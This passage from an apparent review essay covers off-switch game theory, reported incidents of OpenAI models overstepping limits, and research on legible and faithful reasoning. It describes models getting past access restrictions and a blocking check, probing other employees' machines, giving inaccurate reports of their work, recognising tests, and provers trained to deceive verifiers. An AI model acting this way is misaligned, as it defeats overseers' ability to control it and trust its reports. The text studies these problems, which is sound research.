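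Working with a person should remove some of these failures, because the user can open the agent's files, run the tests and overrule it, and she usually answers when it asks. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent will fail with a human partner. The broken promises are more worrying for users. In one run, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. A programmer who receives the same report has to read the code to discover the omission, and many people hand work to an agent to avoid reading the code.

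## Agents told to stop or to stay within limits

A user can overrule a coding agent only if the agent complies. The agent may recognise an instruction to stop and still not follow it, because a policy learns to act on a signal only if acting on it earned reward. An agent with a task to finish also has a reason to resist. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, the agent can work out that it cannot finish the task once somebody has switched it off.

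### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. Their model is an assistance game with a single decision. The robot is considering an action and wants what is best for the human, but it does not know what the action is worth to her. It has three options:

- act at once, which bypasses her;
- tell her what it plans and wait, so that she can approve the action or switch the robot off;
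- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human always judges correctly, she approves the good action and stops the bad one. The first two options are then worth

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 points by leaving the decision to her, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. This reason comes from its uncertainty, since a robot that was certain the action was good would expect 10 points either way.

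Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. She then stops some good actions and approves some bad ones, and deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is worth more than 2 points only when e is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1 point, and the robot does better by acting.

If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is therefore better than acting when

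e < 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot has a reason to defer only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60% confident has a reason to defer if it thinks the human errs less than 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence that threshold falls to 1%. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

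Sometimes this is what a designer wants. Hadfield-Menell's team give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, and consider it irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For other cases, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

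σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s measures how strongly the human's chance of approving an action rises with its true value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of her judgement. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The assumptions behind this formula are rarely realistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

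Making the robot doubt everything would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot in the example could find out by itself whether the action was good, it would score 6 without her, the same as if it deferred to a perfect judge and more than if it deferred to anyone else. It might then disable the switch before investigating.

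### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which isn't true of someone supervising an agent that has just read thousands of files. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side private information and find that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a rational human may sometimes act without letting her decide whether to switch it off.

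In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
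|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the question. Her best reply is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She can then infer from the question that the code is newer, and she again approves only on version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

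The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. She would then approve only a match, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed.

Partial remedies are less reliable. In some games, allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the human better information can also make the assistant defer less. In a version of the file example with three operating systems, the best assistant asks about every piece of code when the human sees only part of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best average score rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking.

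The team leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Their game has one round, a rational human and no penalty for asking. But an agent that has worked for eight hours and reports in one paragraph cannot pass on everything it observed, so the condition under which full deference loses nothing will rarely hold. The higher score in the table also may not mean a better outcome, because the scoring leaves out the value a person may place on having the last word over her own computer.

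### Deference as a commitment

In both games, the agent defers only while it expects a better result from deferring. The alternative is to train deference as a commitment, so that the agent stops when an authorised person tells it to, regardless of how it rates her judgement.

In early work from 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to change an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell's team, the best this achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent also has no reason to protect the switch.

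Developers now try to train the behaviour directly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, although it may object openly or refuse to take part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies on its ranking of instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a later revision left this ranking essentially unchanged but let users override the principle on controlling side effects. Users can therefore give the agent freedom that it has no authority to give itself.

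The main argument for a commitment is that an agent may be wrong about how reliable it is. If an agent is 99% confident and the human errs 20% of the time, the agent's own estimate favors acting. The table compares the two choices when the agent's confidence is justified and when it is right only 60% of the time. A good action gains 10 points in every case.

| | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
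| Right 99% of the time, a bad action loses 10 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Right 60% of the time, a bad action loses 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Right 99% of the time, a bad action loses 100 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Right 60% of the time, a bad action loses 100 | −34 | −3.2 |

When losses are small, a commitment to defer gives up 1.9 points if the agent is as good as it thinks and gains 2 if it is not, so it is worthwhile on average only if at least about half of such agents are overconfident. When losses are 100, it is worthwhile if more than about 4% are. Like insurance, a commitment makes most sense for actions that could do serious damage.

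One objection is that such an agent would also obey the toddler. A commitment therefore needs a rule about whose instructions count. This rule cannot depend on the agent's opinion of a person's competence, because the agent could then ignore anyone it judged incompetent. Developers can limit the damage from a foolish instruction by making the commitment cover orders to stop but not every order. This is still imperfect, since a car that stops suddenly on a motorway is dangerous.

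Another objection, which follows from the file example, is that handing a decision to someone who lacks the facts does not make it a good decision. An agent's commitment to stop when told is of little use unless the agent also reports honestly, because otherwise the person may not be able to tell when to stop it. In the terms of the off-switch game, a misleading report raises e.

It is also hard to know what an agent has learned from training. An agent rewarded for stopping when a user types "stop" may learn to respond only to that cue, much as the horse Clever Hans learned to follow his questioner's posture. It might not treat a blocked connection, or an instruction from six hours earlier, as a reason to stop.

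None of these objections is a reason to let an agent decide, based on its own confidence, whether to follow a limit that a person has stated. Inferring what she wants is better suited to matters she left open, such as which of two harmless file names she would prefer. If the agent may treat her limits as something to infer too, they won't hold when it is most convinced that she is wrong.

### A result posted in public

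An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions, systems and data that a person has permitted for a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how an internal model had gone beyond its scope. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

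OpenAI gave the model a task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model found a significant improvement. It followed the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's, and these tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and submitted its result publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

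Because the two instructions conflicted, the model may have misread "only to Slack" as a default that the contest's rules replaced. That might explain why it set out to post on GitHub, but it hardly explains why it spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. Those restrictions reinforced OpenAI's instruction, and if the model was unsure which rule applied, it could have asked.

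Another case from the same deployment is clearer. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to obtain them. An automatic check blocked the attempt. The model then worked around the check and said so in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, which gave anyone reading along a chance to intervene. It had understood the limit and disregarded it, so a better understanding of instructions would not have helped.

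Agents may also break limits because they forget them. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Researchers could separate the causes by running the same task several times with small changes. If repeating the limit just before the critical step prevents the violation, the agent had probably forgotten the limit. If stating which instruction takes priority prevents the violation, the agent had probably misread the situation. If the violation persists under both changes, that suggests the agent disregarded the limit. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

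### What OpenAI changed

The company paused internal access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. Besides the training on remembering instructions, it added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

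OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other running machines assigned to its user and tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. It had no good reason to do so. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out.

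OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. That is encouraging, but the company gave no rates, and the replays could not reproduce the original situations exactly. The result is also better evidence about the monitor than about the model, because catching an unwanted action prevents harm even though the model still attempted it.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

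Two months later, the same problem kept OpenAI from releasing a model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October to handle more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release because the model had not met the company's standards for safety and alignment.

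In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when this was unsafe and did not always tell users accurately what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

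These reports all draw on one interview that Jain gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. They do not describe the tasks, the exact limits or how often the model crossed them, so it is unclear from them whether the model misread its permissions or disregarded them. Its inaccurate accounts to users matter in either case, because a misinformed user cannot correct a misreading or stop a violation.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles.

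A made-up example shows how training can produce this trade-off. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, can finish it only by crossing a limit, and loses 50 points whenever a monitor detects the violation. If the monitor detects 15% of violations, the average penalty is 7.5 points, so training rewards crossing the limit. If it detects 25%, the average penalty is 12.5 points, so training rewards stopping. But if the monitor also wrongly flags 25% of legitimate attempts to overcome an obstacle, the agent learns to give up on ordinary difficulties too. To train an agent that is both persistent and obedient, the developer needs a way to distinguish difficulties from prohibitions during training.

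OpenAI said it would investigate why the model had become worse in these respects and keep refining the model underneath it.

### Developments since October

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that it performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This suggests that honest reporting remains a weak point. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how much better the new model keeps to its scope than GPT-6.1 Astra did.

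The advice to developers has also become more specific. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to keep working on reasonable assumptions if it can reverse them. The prompts also tell it to stop and ask when the scope of the task changes substantially, when something blocks it or when the user has to make a decision, and to check before doing anything irreversible. Under these instructions, the long-running model should have returned to the user when it was blocked.

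OpenAI has built a central system for stopping its research models that does not depend on their willingness to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but reaching that decision can take much longer. On 20 September, a different research model that was supposed to work offline reached the internet during training. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

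Almost everything known about these episodes comes from OpenAI. Its disclosures show that capable models sometimes cross limits, and that at least one did so knowingly, but not how common this is, because the company has not said how many sessions it examined or in how many of them a limit stood between the model and its goal. California filed a lawsuit in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control. Even if a court accepts that number, it does not show how often such incidents occur.

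As models get better at recognising tests, good test results also become weaker evidence of how they behave in actual use, since a model may keep to its limits because it has recognised the test. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

Outside researchers may soon be able to check more of this. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to internal models, training data and monitoring records. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether the models have tried to do so in internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees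 tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

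## Mathematical solutions that a weaker reader can check

Even an agent's honest report is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. Legibility is how easily a less capable reader can follow and check a system's output. A skill-compatible chess engine leaves positions that its weaker partner can handle, and a legible solution helps its reader in a similar way. Researchers often study legibility in mathematics because a program can check the final answer, which shows whether a reader judged the solution correctly.

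### Correct answers with unreadable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

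The researchers showed solutions from different stages of training to people who had 45 seconds to judge each one. They judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately than those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

The decline occurs because nothing in this training favours clarity: a garbled solution receives the same reward as a clear one if both end in the same number.

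### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, to keep solutions readable. The verifier is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover is a much larger model that writes solutions in one of two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role.

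The aim is a prover and a verifier that together have two properties:

- Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including the most convincing ones that a prover of the same kind can write.

A verifier should accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. The second condition is called soundness, and a verifier that accepted everything would fail it. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier could achieve it by rejecting everything, which would make it useless. Neural networks cannot meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for high rates of correct acceptance and rejection.

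Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. It sees equal numbers of each, written by the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier, which no longer changes.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original state.

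In this made-up example of how the reward works, the prover writes four solutions to one problem. The verifier's scores are shown relative to their average.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| B, wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C, correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover's solutions have to be both correct and clear, so Solution C, which is correct but unconvincing, earns no more than a wrong one.

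Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave points for convincing the verifier only if the answer suited the role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors.

With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Its errors also became harder to spot. One early solution, to a problem about selling lemonade, rambled about the seller's motives. A later one was to a problem in which Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution sets out each step neatly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so Tom and Jerry buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead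 of $75.

The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check anything, while a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They do not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of both failures.

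### The test with human checkers

In the main human test, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. They were not told whether they were right, and none worked for more than four hours, which limited the effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved considerably more problems. The training used only the small verifier's scores, so the verifier was a workable substitute for human judges.

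The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. Practice should have improved the later judgements, so the most likely alternative explanation for the decline is fatigue.

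If the decline is real, the method makes honest solutions easier to check but also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The verifier trains on new sneaky solutions in every round and becomes harder to fool, but human readers get no such training. Readers with ten minutes instead of 45 seconds might catch more of the model's errors, but the study did not test this.

### The cost in accuracy

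The legible model solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

Whether legibility is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many of the wrong answers the reader catches. Suppose each model attempts 100 problems. The accurate model gets 20 wrong, and if nobody can follow its solutions, the reader may accept all 20. The legible model gets 40 wrong, but if the reader catches 90% of these errors, she accepts only four and knows that the other 36 problems are still unsolved. She might prefer the accurate model for homework, but she would probably prefer the legible one for designing a bridge.

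The tax may also be smaller than the experiment suggests. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, but Kirchner and colleagues point out that these tasks could be separated. One model could solve the problem in whatever way works best, and another could turn the result into a clear solution.

### Separating solving from explaining

To test this idea, Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

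Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the faithful translator's solution if its answer is correct but doesn't have to if it is wrong, so a system can count as checkable even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

The table shows how many of 1,024 school arithmetic problems each system solved.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
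| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell. This is mostly by design, because the translator loses points whenever it changes the answer. It is less clear whether its solutions are easier to check. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier than in the first, and Kim and Lee noticed that the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and better structured, but they did not test the solutions with people.

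The 22.3% figure probably overstates the advantage over the joint method. The joint model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning privately first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of its loss. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator were based on Llama 2 and had 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The result shows that separation can work on easy problems, but not that it would preserve accuracy or legibility on difficult ones.

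A translator may also make wrong answers look better. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. In the game that Kim and Lee analyse mathematically, the faithful translator is rewarded for presenting the solver's answer convincingly even when that answer is wrong, so in those cases it does the same job as the sneaky translator. The experiment's reward subtracts points for convincing versions of a wrong answer, but the reader still depends on a verifier that can spot the error.

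### Letting a weaker model finish the reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured the legibility of reasoning traces, the long series of steps that reasoning models write before they answer. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 existing open models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

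They then showed the beginning of a correct trace to a much weaker model and had it finish the problem. Transfer utility is the weak model's average success rate over beginnings of different lengths. The table shows made-up success rates for three traces.

| Share of trace shown | A: explains each step | B: skips the key steps | C: states the answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
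| 50% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer utility | 65% | 40% | 100% |

Trace A rightly scores higher than B, but C, which explains nothing, scores highest. Roytburg and colleagues added a second measure to catch such cases. It is high when the weak model's first correct answers are spread evenly along the trace.

The full results only partly support the abstract's claim that traces from the most accurate and most efficient models have the lowest transfer utility. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks 11th of 12 in transfer utility, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranks first, and the fourth most accurate, DeepSeek-R1, ranks third. Gemma-3-12B, which writes the shortest traces, ranks seventh.

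Across all combinations of model and subject, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, at most a moderate tendency. It is only about −0.17 when calculated from the overall ranks of the 12 models. The paper gives a narrow confidence interval for the first figure (−0.42 to −0.36), but this accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of traces, so a different set of 12 models could give a very different result.

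Kimi ranked first partly because of the problem with trace C. When the researchers left out beginnings that already stated the answer, Kimi fell to sixth in maths, ninth in science and fourth in logic. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three in every subject, so a fairly accurate model can still write traces that help a weaker one.

In maths, transfer utility also predicted how well weak models could check a trace. When a weak model flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. For one weak model, the correlation was 0.90 when the researchers had inserted the errors and 0.87 when the errors were natural. In science, no such link remained after the researchers accounted for length. A reader can redo a calculation from the page, but clear writing does not help her verify a fact she cannot look up.

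Common training methods may do little to preserve this quality. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with three reward models and found that, among correct solutions, the scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility.

### A small model as a substitute for a person

Human checkers are slow and expensive, so developers can substitute a small model, which they can run millions of times. This substitution worked in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, who were surprised that solutions that were easier for the small verifier to check were also easier for people. But they tested only school arithmetic, and neither Kim and Lee nor Roytburg and colleagues included human readers.

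People may react differently from weak models to longer reasoning. Transfer utility was higher for models with longer traces (a correlation of 0.68), perhaps because long traces leave fewer gaps for a weak model to fill. But in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had to find errors in reasoning traces complained that the traces were too long and repetitive. They lost track when the reasoning jumped ahead or went back to correct itself. They also read selectively, some looking first at the plan and others at the key assumptions. Some searched the web to check a step.

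In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants who read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces found them less helpful for understanding the model's conclusion than other participants found summaries or later explanations of the same traces. DeepSeek-R1 did well on transfer utility, but the study that measured this compared its traces with those of other models rather than with summaries, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the best text for a small model may not be the best text for a person, which is a point in favour of a separate translator.

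Such ratings have their own weakness, since a reader can feel she understands a solution and still miss the error in it. Kirchner and colleagues used a stricter test, asking people whether a solution was correct.

Weakened chess engines do not make the same mistakes as weak human players, and a small verifier may likewise miss different errors than people do. A verifier trained on records of human checking might be a better substitute for human readers, but someone would first have to collect those records.

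### Whether readable reasoning is the real reasoning

A reader who can check a proof does not need to know how the model found it. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, even if its steps are completely different from the solver's. That is enough for a maths problem, but someone who wants to know why an agent tried to get around a restriction, or what it is likely to do next, needs written reasoning that reflects what led to the action.

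Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell from a trace which steps mattered. They cut each trace after every step and had the model finish it 50 times from there. The importance of a step is

P(same final answer | trace including the step) − P(same final answer | trace before the step).

In one trace, two steps looked almost the same because each raised the possibility of an error. The first did not change the probability, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and increased it from about 52% to 94%.

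Language models that tried to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Extra training for the task helped considerably with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one. It seems easier to tell from the text where a solution goes wrong than what makes it succeed.

Often the answer hardly depended on the written steps. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 24% of responses were on course for the correct answer from the first step to the last, rising to 61% with the model's reasoning mode switched on. These results come from small models solving maths problems, and a step that does not change the answer can still be necessary to a proof. But a reader who assumes that each written step helped to produce the answer will often be wrong.

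Du and colleagues also cite experiments in which models used a hint from the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work they cite found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If so, reading an agent's reasoning is more informative when the task is hard, and least informative about actions the agent could choose without writing anything down.

Rewarding a model for clear reasoning would not necessarily make that reasoning more faithful. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure could make a model more likely to hide its intentions. This is another argument for leaving the solver's reasoning alone and training a separate translator, although anyone monitoring the solver would still have to read the original reasoning.

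### Reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study one way reasoning can become harder to read. They define language drift as the distance between a model's text and what people would write. They prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer puts no limit on this drift, whereas training on a fixed set of example solutions does.

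They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This sounds as if unreadable reasoning were the unavoidable price of accuracy, but the theorem shows less than that, because drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do but gives the correct answer with probability p. Its drift is

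0.9 × ln(0.9 / p) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / (1 − p)).

This is 0.14 if p is 99% and 0.37 if p is 99.9%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. As p rises, the model moves further from people, even though its reasoning stays word for word the same.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, typical human reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words with a different meaning. This is a fair point about very hard problems, but the theorem does not show how much drift a useful level of accuracy requires.

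Practical evidence suggests that making a model's reasoning more readable causes some loss of performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that an early version switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. A language penalty made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, the drift also differed between training runs with the same starting model and problems. Self-play agents in the cooking game similarly developed different conventions. So even a model trained on the same tasks may be unable to follow another model's reasoning well enough to monitor it.

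## Experts advised by a model: when the pair does worse than one alone

A reader can check a legible maths solution step by step, but a doctor who asks a model about a patient often has to act before she can check the answer. She must therefore decide whether to believe it. How much the model helps her then depends on what she knows about it, especially whether she can tell when it is wrong.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

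*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

To compare tests with different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, the pairs scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64) but lower than the person or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

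The average hides large differences between experiments:

| Type of experiment | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI system was better alone | −0.54 |
| The task was to choose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Most of these systems were not generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers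 checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, so the loss is probably not limited to older systems.

### What the doctor has to be able to tell

Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of cases and a model on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, they would on average do as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
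|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

If she always copies the model, she gets 90 cases right. If she could always pick the right answer when one of them had it, she would get 98. To do better than 90, she has to keep her own answer in many of the 8 cases where only she is right, but in few of the 18 where only the model is right. If she keeps it in a share k of the 8 and a share m of the 18, the pair's score is

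72 + 8k + 18(1 − m) = 90 + 8k − 18m.

The pair scores higher than the model's 90 only if the doctor keeps her own answer at more than 2.25 times the rate when she is right and the model is wrong as when the model is right and she is wrong. A doctor who cannot tell these cases apart keeps her answer equally often in both. If she keeps it in half of all disagreements, the pair scores 85, which is worse than the model alone. If she keeps it in 75% of the disagreements where she is right and 25% of those where the model is right, the pair scores 91.5.

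Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, which lowers k. Under-reliance means rejecting the model's advice when it is right, which raises m. Telling doctors to trust the model less is likely to raise both k and m, so it can reduce over-reliance and still lower the score.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task and worse than the AI alone on another. People classified photos of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI were the same in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

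### Trials with doctors

In an early trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only their usual resources. The 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, and access to the model made no significant difference to their scores (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*).

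*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. In one version the model gave its opinion first, and in the other the clinician did.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could change their own answer.

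| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
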